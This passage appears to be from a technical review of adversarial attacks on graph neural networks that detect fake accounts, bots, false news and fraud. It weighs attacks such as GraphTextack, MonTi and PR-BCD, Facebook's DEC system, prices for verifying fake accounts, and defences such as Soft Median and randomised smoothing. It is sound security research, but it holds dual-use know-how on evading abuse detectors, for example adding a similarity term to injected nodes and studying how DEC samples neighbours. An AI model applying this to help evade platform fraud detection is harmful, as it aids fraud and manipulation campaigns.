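AFGSM and TDGIA choose features as numbers, but a real account has a written profile. Some newer systems use a language model to convert each node's text into numbers for the GNN, which makes it hard for an attacker to use gradients to choose the words. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) presents a poisoning attack on these systems that uses queries and an evolutionary search, without a surrogate model.

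If an attacker adds r nodes to a graph of n nodes, and each new node has up to k links and one of F possible sets of features, the search space has about n^(r·k) · F^r options. Adding a single paper to the PubMed graph, with five links and a choice of three classes to imitate, gives about 9 × 10^21 options.

GraphTextack makes the search manageable by adding one node at a time. Each candidate is a list of links and a class for the new node, and the attack draws the node's features from real nodes of that class. It scores each candidate by how much the model's confidence changes within two links of the new node, and by the new node's PageRank. It then combines and mutates the best candidates, much as EvA does. After a fixed number of generations, it adds the best candidate to the graph and starts searching for the next one.

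With P candidates, one generation takes time proportional to

$$P \cdot (r \cdot k^2 + m)$$

where m is the number of links in the graph. Ma and colleagues conclude that the runtime is effectively linear in the size of the graph, but this is the cost of adding one node. Their experiments set the number of new nodes at 1% to 5%, which on arXiv would mean up to about 8,500 separate searches. If r grows with n, the total runtime grows with n·m, and so with n² when the average number of links stays the same.

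The queries may be a bigger obstacle. With 20 candidates and 10 generations, for example, the attacker would have to query the model on 200 altered graphs for each new node. Adding 197 nodes to PubMed, or 1% of its nodes, would take about 39,000 queries. Ma and colleagues describe the queries as lightweight, but on a live platform each one could mean opening an account and getting its links accepted.

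They compared GraphTextack with 12 other attacks on five graphs. These are the accuracies of a GNN with language-model features, with the strongest competing attack chosen separately for each result:

| Graph | No attack | GraphTextack, 1% | Best other, 1% | GraphTextack, 5% | Best other, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.0% | 75.5% | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| PubMed | 71.7% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 42.1% | 43.1% |
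| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 76.3% | 71.7% | 71.9% | 61.4% | 61.0% |
| arXiv | 75.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| Products (sample) | 83.5% | 79.0% | 78.9% | 69.1% | 69.5% |

GraphTextack leads by at most 1.5 points, and many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. Its main advantage is consistency, because the second-best attack varied from graph to graph. Ma and colleagues report that it had the lowest average runtime per new node.

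In one test, about a third of the attack's damage came from including the change in confidence, which the attacker measures through queries, in the score. On WikiCS with a 5% budget, the attack lowered the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 61.4% using the full score. Accuracy fell to 62.0% when the score left out PageRank, and to 66.8% when it left out the change in confidence.

### Can a platform filter out the fake accounts?

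Choosing the features of fake accounts can also make them easier to detect. Chen and colleagues show that in the kind of attack used in their proof, optimising a new node's features never makes it more similar to its target, and usually makes it less similar. They measure similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 for feature lists that point in the same direction and negative for those that point in opposing directions.

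A platform can defend against fake accounts by ignoring links between accounts that are too dissimilar. When Chen and colleagues tested GNNGuard, an existing defence of this kind, injection attacks, which add fake accounts, did "little-to-no damage", while attacks on existing links still changed some predictions.

Their reply on the attacker's behalf is to include similarity in the objective. The attacker minimises

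$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{r} \sum_{w} s_w$$

where L_atk falls as the model's predictions get worse, s_w is the similarity between new node w and its neighbours, and λ sets how much similarity matters. The extra term needs only the features of the new nodes and their neighbours, so it adds little computation. In tests with 38 defended models on six benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that attacks with this term got past the filters and did more damage than earlier injection attacks.

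Doing this weakens the attack. Suppose the platform ignores links between accounts whose profile scores differ by more than 0.6. Account A scores 0.9, so its new friends must score at least 0.3, and the attacker needs five of them instead of two to bring A's average below 0.5. If the limit is 0.4, the new friends must score at least 0.5, and no number of them can bring the average below 0.5. But a strict limit also removes links between genuine friends with different profiles.

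Zheng and colleagues argue that attackers should base such constraints on what a defender can detect. For example, Nettack preserves the distribution of links per node, but a platform that noticed a change in it would still not know which accounts were fake. They also warn that a constraint designed to evade one defence may weaken the attack against others.

Attackers can also make fake accounts look less unusual by copying the features of real ones, as GraphTextack does. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested an injection attack that used real users from other graphs and optimised only their links. None of the altered graphs had a lower similarity score than the lowest in the training data, so a simple threshold would not have caught the attack. But when Wang and colleagues gave AFGSM's new nodes random features from the original graph and optimised only the links,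 the attack still worked but was significantly weaker.

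## Does the cost of computing protect a large platform?

Computing requirements protect a large platform only to a limited extent. An attacker has to learn enough about the graph and the model to work out which changes to make, compute those changes, and then make them with real accounts. The quadratic growth in memory and runtime affects only the computation, and only when the attack searches all pairs of accounts. An outsider usually finds it harder to get the information and make the links than to do the computation.

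### Computing the attack

Almost all of the n² pairs are links between strangers, which no outsider can create. A person who runs s accounts can add only links that include one of those accounts, which leaves about s·n pairs. The table shows the difference for the Facebook network of 2011, with its 721 million accounts, if a program stores 4 bytes per pair and computes a trillion derivatives per second:

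| Links the attacker can change | Pairs | Memory | Time for one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 2.6 × 10^17 | 1 exabyte | 3 days |
| Those of 1,000 attacker accounts | 7.2 × 10^11 | 2.9 TB | 0.7 seconds |
| Those of one account | 7.2 × 10^8 | 2.9 GB | 0.7 milliseconds |

These figures leave out the GNN itself, whose cost grows only with the number of links.

Even an attacker who could link strangers would need terabytes of memory rather than exabytes. PR-BCD works on a sample of pairs, so on a network this large the GNN would use most of the memory. Geisler and colleagues needed about 30 GB to train a three-layer GCN on Products. The Facebook network has about 300 times as many nodes and 1,100 times as many links, so the same model would need about 9 to 33 TB, or the memory of roughly 100 to 400 GPUs with 80 GB each. A state or a large technology company could afford that, but most fraudsters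 could not.

It is less clear how well such an attack would work. With a budget of 1% of all friendships and a block just large enough to hold it, 400 rounds would sample about one pair in 950,000. Nobody has tested a global attack with such a small sample.

Attacking a single account takes far less computation. On Papers100M, which has 111 million nodes, PR-BCD took about seven minutes per target. The quadratic growth in computation therefore rules out dense global attacks on a large platform but does little to protect any particular account.

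### Learning the graph and the model

Geisler and colleagues think publishing their attacks carries little risk because the attacker needs perfect knowledge of the graph, the model and the labels. In Li and colleagues' tests, the attacker knows the graph and the labels but not the model.

An outside attacker has much less information. Users can hide their friend lists, and the platform keeps many features private, such as the devices that an account uses. The attacker knows which of their own accounts are fake but has to guess whether other people's are. The model's parameters are also secret.

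Missing links may be the smallest of these problems for an attack on one account, as Nettack's results on partial graphs suggest. A surrogate model can partly replace the missing parameters. Missing features are harder to work around, because an attacker can't build a good surrogate without knowing which features the real model uses.

### What Facebook's system looked at

Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, describe a system (DEC) that Facebook had by then run for more than two years. It looks for abusive accounts that simpler rules and classifiers have missed, including fake accounts and real ones that an attacker has hijacked. DEC is not a GNN, but it also judges an account by its surroundings:

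1. Start from the account and follow its connections, usually for two steps. These lead to friends and friends of friends, and also to groups, photos, devices and IP addresses.
2. Collect the properties of everything found, such as the age of each friend's account. If a feature would draw on more than 50 neighbours, pick 50 at random.
3. Summarise each property with statistics such as its mean, its variance and its 25th and 75th percentiles. This gives more than 20,000 features per account.
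4. Use a neural network to compress these features into about a hundred numbers. In the researchers' evaluation, it learned from more than 30 million labels that came from automated systems and user reports.
5. Turn those numbers into a score for each type of abuse with decision trees, which learned from 240,000 labels by human reviewers.

DEC leaves out the account's own properties. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues found that a spam detector came to depend mainly on whether a user had posted a web link, so it flagged almost everyone who posted links. Spammers could also get around such a rule by putting the link in a picture.

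An attacker has different amounts of control over the possible inputs:

| Input | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The account's own profile and posts | The attacker, but DEC leaves these out |
| Who its friends are | The attacker sends requests, and other people accept or refuse them |
| Its friends' account ages, groups and friend requests | The friends |
| Its device and IP address | The attacker |
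| Other accounts on the same device or IP address | Whoever runs them |

The summary statistics make these inputs harder to manipulate than a plain average. Suppose a fake account's 20 friends are all one-month-old accounts, and its operator wants them to look established. Adding two friends with ten-year-old accounts raises the average age from 1 month to about 12. But it takes seven such friends to raise the 75th percentile and about 60 to raise the 25th, and the minimum doesn't change however many are added. An attacker who planned links for the averaging detector would have changed the mean, the variance and the maximum, but the minimum and both percentiles would still look suspicious.

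Random sampling leaves the attacker somewhat uncertain whether DEC will use a particular new friend. If an account has 200 friends, each has a one in four chance of being among the 50 that DEC picks, and DEC picks again each time it classifies the account. If an account has 50 friends or fewer, DEC uses all of them, so sampling adds no uncertainty.

Gradient attacks also don't apply directly to the decision trees, because the trees' output is constant between jumps. An attacker would need a differentiable surrogate, or a search like EvA's that uses only the model's output.

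Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker can decide how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. They add that befriending many real users takes too many resources at scale and leaves traces, such as many rejected requests. The argument is weaker when fake accounts befriend each other, because the attacker then controls the friends' properties too. Xu and colleagues treat that case separately.

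The researchers, mostly Facebook employees evaluating their own system, estimate that DEC reduced the number of abusive accounts on Facebook by 27% beyond what other systems had achieved and led to action against hundreds of millions of accounts. They report no signs that attackers had adapted to its features during the evaluation, but a successful attacker would be hard for them to detect.

The computation required also limited Facebook, since a platform has to classify every account, while an attacker may care about only one. An account with 190 friends, the average in 2011, has about 36,000 two-step routes to other accounts, but DEC typically looks at hundreds of neighbours. DEC also doesn't reclassify an account after every action, and checks it less often the longer it has been on the platform. Xu and colleagues were experimenting with GNNs in 2021 and saw signs of better results, but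 training took much more computation, and they knew of no graph-learning method shown to work on billions of nodes.

DEC was one of several checks. *TIES* (2020) describes another Facebook system, which classifies accounts and posts by how they interact with others over time. Adding links to evade a graph-based detector would not erase an account's past behaviour.

### Attacks on detectors of bots, false news and fraud

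The published experiments closest to this setting don't attack DEC itself, but three papers attack GNNs that do similar jobs. In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023) try to hide a Twitter bot by creating a second bot that follows it or one of its neighbours. Both bots have to pass as human. The attack trains a substitute detector and uses it to design the new bot's profile and choose which account it follows.

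*Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) studies detectors that judge a news post by who shares it. A false story looks more credible if the people who share it also share true ones. In the main experiments, accounts that have already shared a false story then share other posts. The attack uses reinforcement learning to coordinate three groups: cheap bots, partly automated accounts, and paid users with a good posting history. It can only add shares, because the platform may keep a record of deleted ones.

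*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) presents MonTi, an attack meant to hide whole groups of fraudulent nodes at once. MonTi uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to design all the new nodes and their links together. It can give some new nodes more links than others, whereas earlier injection attacks gave each the same number.

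These are the conditions of the three experiments:

| Target | What the attacker knows | Largest graph attacked | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | Links and features, but not the model | About 50,000 accounts, 1 million links | One new account with one link |
| False news | Links, features, labels and the type of GNN | 576,000 users and posts, 3.1 million shares | 1,600 accounts, with one to five new shares each |
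| Fraud gangs | Links, features and some labels | 123,000 insurance claims, 0.9 million links | New nodes equal to 5% or 20% of the gang and its neighbours, up to a cap |

The attacker in the bot experiment also needs labels to train the substitute. All three attackers therefore know more than most outsiders would.

The bot attack succeeded against 74% to 94% of targets on TwiBot-22, a Twitter dataset, depending on the detector. The detectors caught the new bot 3% to 13% of the time. These numbers are hard to interpret because Wang, Nie and colleagues count a success whenever the detector classifies the target as human, and they don't report how often it did so before the attack. Only about 9% of the accounts are bots, so a detector could miss many of them and still be accurate overall.

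The choice of substitute affected the new bot more than the target. When the researchers replaced their substitute with a GCN, which ignores link types, the attack still hid 75% to 84% of targets. But the detectors caught the new bot 67% to 80% of the time, so the operator would usually have lost the new bot while hiding the target.

In the false-news experiment, success depended heavily on the detector. The table shows the share of false stories that each detector misclassified after the attack, compared with random sharing by the same kinds of account:

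| Detector | Politifact, random | Politifact, attack | Gossipcop, random | Gossipcop, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45% | 92% | 28% | 64% |
| GAT | 14% | 33% | 6% | 21% |
| GraphSAGE | 13% | 28% | 25% | 36% |

The detectors misclassified 12% to 20% of all posts before the attack, so some of the lower figures may mostly reflect ordinary errors. A platform that used a GAT or GraphSAGE would have faced a far weaker attack than one that used a GCN, even though the attacker knew which type of GNN the platform used.

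Widely shared stories were the hardest to disguise. In a test with only paid users, the attack fooled the GCN on 30% of Politifact stories with fewer than 10 shares and 6% of those with at least 100. On Gossipcop, the rates were 22% and 2%. Well-connected accounts have the same advantage. But every story has few shares when it first appears, which is when a platform would most like to catch it.

Choi and colleagues do report error rates before the attack. They tested MonTi on three detectors designed for fraud, with a GCN as the surrogate. These are the shares of fraudulent nodes that the detectors misclassified before and after:

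| Detector | News articles | Yelp reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48% → 88% | 30% → 56% | 16% → 19% |
| PC-GNN | 56% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 16% → 20% |
| GAGA | 22% → 41% | 28% → 30% | 16% → 27% |

The damage from MonTi ranged from almost none to severe. On the insurance claims, it raised the misclassification rate of an ordinary GCN from 28% to 99% when the attacker used another GCN as the surrogate. Detectors designed for fraud resisted the attack much better on the same data, probably in part because they are designed for graphs where fraudulent nodes link to honest ones.

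Larger gangs were easier to hide. MonTi raised CARE-GNN's error rate from 48% to 59% for news gangs with up to 10 nodes, including neighbours, and from 55% to 99% for those with more than 1,000. Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are a particular threat, but larger gangs usually also had more fake nodes, because the budget grows with gang size up to the cap.

The budgets also understate the work an attack would take. They allowed an average of up to about 47 links per new node on the news graph and 84 on the Yelp graph. The nodes in the news graph are articles, and two are linked if several of the same users tweeted both. To add one link, a gang would have to publish an article and get several accounts to tweet both it and another article.

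### Did computing limit these attacks?

Some of the attacks ran into computing limits, mostly because of how they worked. G²A2C, a reinforcement-learning attack that Choi and colleagues used for comparison, ran out of memory on the news graph, which has only 16,488 nodes but an average of nearly 470 links per node. Cluster Attack, also used for comparison, had not finished on the insurance claims after five days. MonTi completed every test and was the fastest overall. It selects a limited number of promising nodes near the gang before designing the links.

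Wang, Dou and colleagues list heavy computation as one of the main limitations of their attack on Gossipcop. Their 1,600 accounts could share any of 10,333 posts, giving at most 16.5 million possible shares, compared with 5.8 billion for all users. Having 16.5 million options is not especially many for a gradient-based attack, but theirs used reinforcement learning, which is slow because it has to try many combinations of shares.

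Wang, Nie and colleagues couldn't fit the whole TwiBot-22 graph, with a million users and 170 million links, in GPU memory, so they attacked five parts of about 50,000 accounts each. The links would take about 3.4 GB in the sparse format that Geisler and colleagues use, so the problem was probably the software or the other data on the GPU.

The researchers trained an attack on one of five parts of a Twitter dataset, and it succeeded about as often on the other four, with rates of 74% to 94%. If this holds on a real platform, an attacker could train on a small sample of accounts and reuse the result, however large the platform is. But the five parts come from the same dataset, so they may be more alike than two regions of a worldwide network.

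Attackers also did most of the damage without computing the best links. When Choi and colleagues replaced MonTi's links on the news graph with random ones among the gang, nearby nodes and the new nodes, the attack still did 75% to 80% of the damage. In the bot experiment, linking the new bot to a random account near the target worked about as well as choosing the link, with differences of at most three percentage points.

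In both tests, the attack placed links at random only within a small area around the target, and it still designed the new nodes' features. Zheng and colleagues found a much larger benefit from choosing links well when an attacker had to spread fake nodes over tens of thousands of targets. For an attacker with a few targets, being able to place accounts near them may matter more than computing power.

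### Making the changes

An attacker who knows exactly which links to change still has to change them. PR-BCD's attack on Products changed about 1.2 million links, and SGA changed about 100 for an average Reddit post. Nobody has to accept these changes in a test dataset, but on a social network most of the links would belong to other people, who would have to accept them.

An attacker also can't delete friendships between other users, but this matters relatively little because attacks mostly add links. The more serious limit is that real users have to accept the attacker's friend requests.

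Wang, Nie and colleagues made the new bot follow an existing account because a one-way link is easier to establish than a mutual one. If a detector lets an account's followers affect the account's score, outsiders can change that score without anyone's consent. Using only mutual friendships prevents this, as long as users refuse requests from strangers.

The attacker also needs accounts, which are cheap. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, introduced an index of prices for this access, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the index's published *Methodology*, the price is an average weighted by how many verifications each vendor has available.

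The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Prices also vary by platform. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta (which owns Facebook), $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that "the costs are absolutely trivial".

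At these prices, small injection attacks look very cheap. The 500 fake nodes that teams could add in the KDD Cup would cost $130 at the US average. But when the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one large vendor, and more than 90% with another. At a 21% success rate, 500 accounts would cost about $620 if the vendor also charged for failures.

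A global attack would need many more fake accounts. On the Facebook network of 2011, 2% of the friendships is 1.4 billion. At 190 friends per fake account, the attacker would need about 7.2 million accounts, and verifying them would cost around $580,000 at Meta's average price. A wealthy attacker could afford that, but would find it harder to persuade people to accept 1.4 billion friend requests while keeping the accounts from being removed.

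A verification gets an account through registration but doesn't prevent its later removal. In the slides for their work on DEC, Xu and colleagues say that Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration. An attacker who lost 19 of every 20 accounts would pay $5.20 for each survivor instead of $0.26. But many accounts clearly do survive. Xu and colleagues also estimate that abusive accounts made up 5% of monthly active users, or more than 100 million accounts at the time.

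The differences between countries suggest that regulation affects the price more than a platform's size does. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. In April 2025, the UK passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that vendors use to receive codes. Such laws may be less effective at protecting a platform like Facebook, where an attacker can register an account in a country where the price is low and use it elsewhere.

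On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see where an account's phone number comes from, so an attacker has more reason to buy local numbers. The researchers found average price increases of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found no such link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect the increases reflect demand from influence campaigns, though prices alone can't show who bought the accounts.

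There is less evidence on whether AI makes accounts cheaper to run after registration. Roozenbeek says generative AI lets bots adapt their messages and seem more human, and the University of Cambridge release mentions a botnet of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. These examples show that operators use AI, but not how much it saves them. The index measures the price of verifications, not the labour of running an account.

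AI agents could plausibly reduce that labour by keeping profiles active and talking to people before sending them friend requests. If more people then accepted, a graph attack would be easier. An agent would still need a phone number for each account, and it couldn't change the age or history of the people it befriended.

### Evidence from real incidents

None of the three experiments attacked a live platform, and none of the papers describes real fraudsters using an optimised graph attack. The papers cite evidence that fraudsters work in groups, pose as ordinary users and run many accounts, none of which requires computing anything about the graph. The Cambridge study documents a market for fake accounts, but not how buyers choose whom to befriend.

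This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because none of these works was designed to find them. The attacks would also be hard to recognise. A friend request that a gradient attack selected looks like any other, so a platform might see only that a group of fake accounts had escaped detection.

Fraudsters may also have little need for an optimised attack. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, PC-GNN missed more than half of the fraudulent nodes on two of the three graphs before any attack.

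## Do defences and robustness tests meet the same limits?

A platform that attacks its own model avoids most of an outsider's problems. It has the parameters, the full graph and its own labels, and it can test a new friendship without anyone having to accept it. It can therefore run the worst-case, white-box tests that Geisler and colleagues recommend. Computation is still a limit, and it can be a bigger one for the platform than for an attacker, because the platform has to protect every account.

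PR-BCD, which searches random samples of node pairs, took 7.4 minutes per target on Papers100M. At that rate, a single GPU would take about 1,560 years to attack all 111 million nodes one at a time. Attacking a random sample of 1,000 nodes would take five days and give the average success rate to within about three percentage points, but it wouldn't show which of the other nodes are vulnerable.

### What a failed attack proves

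The accuracy that a model keeps under an attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, because another set of flips may do more damage. An attack can therefore prove that a model is weak, but not that it is robust.

The bound can be very loose. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, the evolutionary attack EvA lowered a GCN's accuracy 16.5 points further than PR-BCD did. A platform that tested only with PR-BCD would therefore overestimate the model's worst-case accuracy by at least that much.

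Only an exhaustive search removes this doubt, and it is feasible only for tiny attack budgets. A platform can try all 19,716 single changes to one PubMed paper's links, but there are 194 million possible pairs of changes.

### Filtering out suspicious links

Many defences rely on the fact that attacks mostly link dissimilar nodes. Jaccard GCN deletes links between nodes whose features overlap too little, then runs an ordinary GCN. SVD GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation built from its strongest patterns (50 of them in Geisler and colleagues' tests), which removes most links that don't fit those patterns.

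Geisler and colleagues compare how the computational demands of these and other defences grow. Their own defence, Soft Median, and its predecessor, Soft Medoid, both run on a modified graph that links each node to the k = 64 nodes that random walks from it reach most often.

| Model | Memory | Time to prepare the graph | Time to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | m | – | m |
| SVD GCN | n² | m | n² |
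| Jaccard GCN | m | n² | m |
| Soft Medoid | k²·n | n | k²·n |
| Soft Median | k·n | n | k·n |

SVD GCN uses n² memory because its approximation of the sparse graph has a number for nearly every pair of nodes. But a program could store the approximation as two thin matrices and multiply by each in turn, which would take 8 MB for PubMed instead of 1.56 GB. Jaccard GCN should only need to compare nodes that are already linked, which takes time proportional to m. The quadratic scaling may therefore come from how researchers implemented these defences.

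### Soft Median

Where a GCN averages over neighbours, Soft Median gives less weight to those that are far from the middle of the group. It finds the median of each number in the neighbours' lists, then measures the distance c_v between each neighbour v and this middle point. The weights are

$$s_v = \frac{\exp\left(-c_v / (T\sqrt{q})\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left(-c_u / (T\sqrt{q})\right)}$$

where q is the length of each list and T is a setting called the temperature. With a very high temperature, all neighbours count equally, as in an average. With a temperature near zero, only the neighbour closest to the median counts.

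In the fake-account example, account A and its two friends score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Two new friends with a score of 0 lowered the plain average from 0.80 to 0.48. With Soft Median and T = 0.2, the median is 0.7, each new friend gets a weight of only 1.5%, and A's score falls to 0.75, so the platform still flags A. But if a third such friend joins, half the group scores 0, the median drops to 0.35, and A's score falls to 0.30.

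Geisler and colleagues prove that no attacker who controls less than half of the inputs can move the result arbitrarily far. Smaller shifts are still possible, and an attacker who knows about the defence can choose new friends who shift the result more. Adding two friends with scores of 0.5 lowers A's score to 0.70, a larger drop than adding two with scores of 0, because the defence gives more weight to scores closer to the median.

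Soft Median compares each neighbour with a single middle point, while Soft Medoid compares every pair of neighbours. Geisler and colleagues also built Soft Median into PPRGo, the model that takes one weighted average over the most relevant nodes. On Papers100M, this barely changed the time and memory that an attack needed. The table shows the share of targets whose prediction PR-BCD changed:

| Budget, as a share of the target's links | Products, PPRGo | Products, with Soft Median | Papers100M, PPRGo | Papers100M, with Soft Median |
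|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 11% | 90% | 25% |
| 25% | 86% | 8% | 93% | 33% |
| 50% | 93% | 14% | 88% | 28% |
| 100% | 95% | 25% | 98% | 30% |

With a budget of a quarter of the target's links on Papers100M, Soft Median reduced the attack's success rate from about 90% to about 30%. These figures come from 40 targets per budget, so small differences between rows mean little. For Products with a 50% budget, the paper's text gives 1% instead of 14%, but 1% matches the result for random changes.

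A budget of 100% surprisingly did no better than one of 25%, even though an attacker who doubles a node's links controls half of them. Soft Median may be very robust on this graph, or the attack may have missed more damaging links. Soft Median gives almost no weight to neighbours far from the median, so their derivatives are also close to zero and a gradient attack has little information for choosing links.

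### Training on attacked graphs

A platform can also train its model to withstand attacks. In adversarial training, it attacks the current model at each training step, then adjusts the parameters to classify the altered graph correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{B}} \; \sum_i \ell\left(f_\theta(A \oplus P, X)_i,\, y_i\right)$$

Here B is the set of changes the attacker may make, y_i is the correct class of node i, and ℓ is the training loss. The platform must run a new attack at every training step because flips that worked on the old parameters may not work on the new ones. With 500 training steps and 20 gradient steps per attack, for example, training takes 10,000 attack steps. At the speeds Geisler and colleagues measured for PR-BCD on arXiv, these would take between 40 minutes and about four hours. They left adversarial training for future work because of this overhead.

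In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found a serious flaw in earlier tests of the method. Researchers had trained the model on a graph that already contained the test nodes, though not their labels, and then attacked that same graph. A model can pass such a test perfectly by storing a copy of the clean graph and using it when given an altered one. It would still flag account A after A gained two new friends, because it would use A's old links. The stored copy would not help with an account that registered the next day, because it would contain no links for that account.

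Real models can do something similar without storing a copy. Xu, Chen and colleagues, who introduced the PGD attack on graphs, combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes and a second model learns from those labels. The first model predicts the labels from the clean graph, so the second can learn those for the test nodes before the attack. When Gosch and colleagues tested the two methods separately on Cora, self-training accounted for most of the gain in robustness, and adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust.

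They showed the problem most clearly with GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance:

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat A^k H$$

H holds scores computed from each node's own features, Â is the adjacency matrix scaled by the number of links, and the model learns the weights γ. If it puts all the weight on γ₀, the links have no effect. In the flawed test, GPRGNN learned to rely on the features and to reproduce the labels it had already seen, and its accuracy hardly changed under severe attacks.

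Gosch and colleagues therefore keep the test nodes out of the graph during training, a setup that the EvA experiments later adopted.

### Limits for each node

The changes an attacker may make during training also affect what the model learns. A global budget of 5% on Cora-ML allows hundreds of link flips, and most papers in the dataset have fewer than three links, so an attacker can replace a node's entire neighbourhood. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on a small social network against an attack with only a global budget, the model learned to almost ignore the links. When they also limited the changes to each node, the model became more robust and still used the links.

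Their attack, Locally constrained Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (LR-BCD), adds these limits to PR-BCD. After each gradient step, it goes through the sampled pairs from the highest value to the lowest and accepts each change if both nodes and the global budget have room. If A may gain only one link and the values are 0.9 for A–E, 0.8 for A–F and 0.5 for B–F, the attack accepts A–E, skips A–F and accepts B–F if B and F have room. Its time and memory grow with the block size b as PR-BCD's do, provided b is at least n.

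On most graphs, Gosch and colleagues allowed changes to half of a node's links, rounded down. This rule forbids any change to a node with a single link, so it protects some of the nodes that are easiest to attack.

The table shows accuracy on Citeseer with a budget of 25%:

| Model | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| Soft Median | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
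| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN, trained against LR-BCD | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| GPRGNN, trained against PR-BCD | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

Adversarial training made GPRGNN much more robust with little loss of accuracy on the clean graph. Each trained version did best against the attack used in its training, so a platform has to decide which changes a real attacker could make. A GCN gained much less from the same training, probably because it can't adjust how much weight it gives the graph's links.

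These results are also upper bounds. Akhondzadeh and colleagues later found that EvA did more damage than PR-BCD to an adversarially trained GCN and to Soft Median. Soft Median still held up better than most models. EvA needed a budget of at least 20% to push Soft Median's accuracy below that of a network that ignores links, compared with about 5% for many other models. Training against EvA added only a little robustness.

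### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers have often tested defences with flips chosen to fool an undefended GCN. Such a test doesn't show what an attacker who knows about the defence could do. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) reviewed 49 published defences and chose seven, mostly the best-known of each type, before running any experiments. They then designed an adaptive attack for each of the seven.

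The study's main measure for global attacks is based on a curve of a model's accuracy as the attack budget grows. It is the area between that curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores links. For attacks on single nodes, the study uses the whole area under the curve. The adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with the usual tests, which is not the same as a 40-point loss of accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned with equal care.

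The first version of the attack on Jaccard GCN took half an hour of work, because it only had to choose pairs with enough shared features to pass the filter. The attack on SVD GCN took three days. The model's gradients are unstable, so Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how well each possible link fits the graph's strongest patterns and favoured links that would survive the filter. These links often connected nodes that already had many links. With a budget of 2% on Cora-ML, or about 100 flips, the attack lowered the model's accuracy below 24%.

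Most of these experiments used graphs of fewer than 2,500 nodes, because many of the defences don't scale. The researchers also ran PR-BCD on arXiv against a filter similar to Jaccard GCN. The filter helped against flips chosen for an ordinary GCN, but when the attack took the filter into account, it did slightly worse than the ordinary GCN.

Soft Median is harder to test on large graphs. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, flips chosen for a GCN lowered Soft Median's accuracy from 82.4% to 75.2%, while a direct PR-BCD attack lowered it to 69.0%. The direct attack has to calculate how each flip changes the random-walk weights throughout the graph. Geisler and colleagues knew of no efficient way to do this for many nodes at once, so they inverted the full matrix, which is practical only on small graphs. The direct attack therefore doesn't run on Products, although the defence does. Attacking one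 node of PPRGo at a time avoids this problem.

Mujkanovic and colleagues' attacks weakened Soft Median further, although it kept some of its advantage. They also published their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. In an evasion test, this takes only one run of the model per graph. Failing shows that a defence is clearly weak, but passing is little evidence that it is robust. For example, SVD GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs designed to break it.

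### Guarantees from random copies

A certificate proves that no attack within a given limit can change a prediction, and so gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The usual method for GNNs, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote, so the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original model.

Suppose the platform deletes each link with a probability of 0.6, and the classifier labels account A as fake in 95% of the resulting copies. If A adds one friend, the new link is missing from 60% of the copies, and the classifier still labels A as fake in 95% of those. That guarantees "fake" at least 57% of all votes (0.6 × 0.95), so the majority verdict can't change. If A adds two friends, only 36% of the copies lack both links. This guarantees only 34% of the votes, so the verdict could change.

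The copies can also include random new links, so that an attacker's links stand out less. Gosch and colleagues deleted each link with probability 0.6 and added each missing one with probability 0.01. With these settings, a prediction is safe against three new links if about 99% of the copies agree.

The platform has to estimate this share from a sample, which is why certificates need so many forward passes. If 100 copies all give the same result, the platform can be 95% confident only that the true share is above 97%. Showing that it is above 99% takes about 300 copies with the same result, and more if any differ. Gosch and colleagues used 100,000. The same copies can be used for every node, but at one second per copy they would still take 28 hours.

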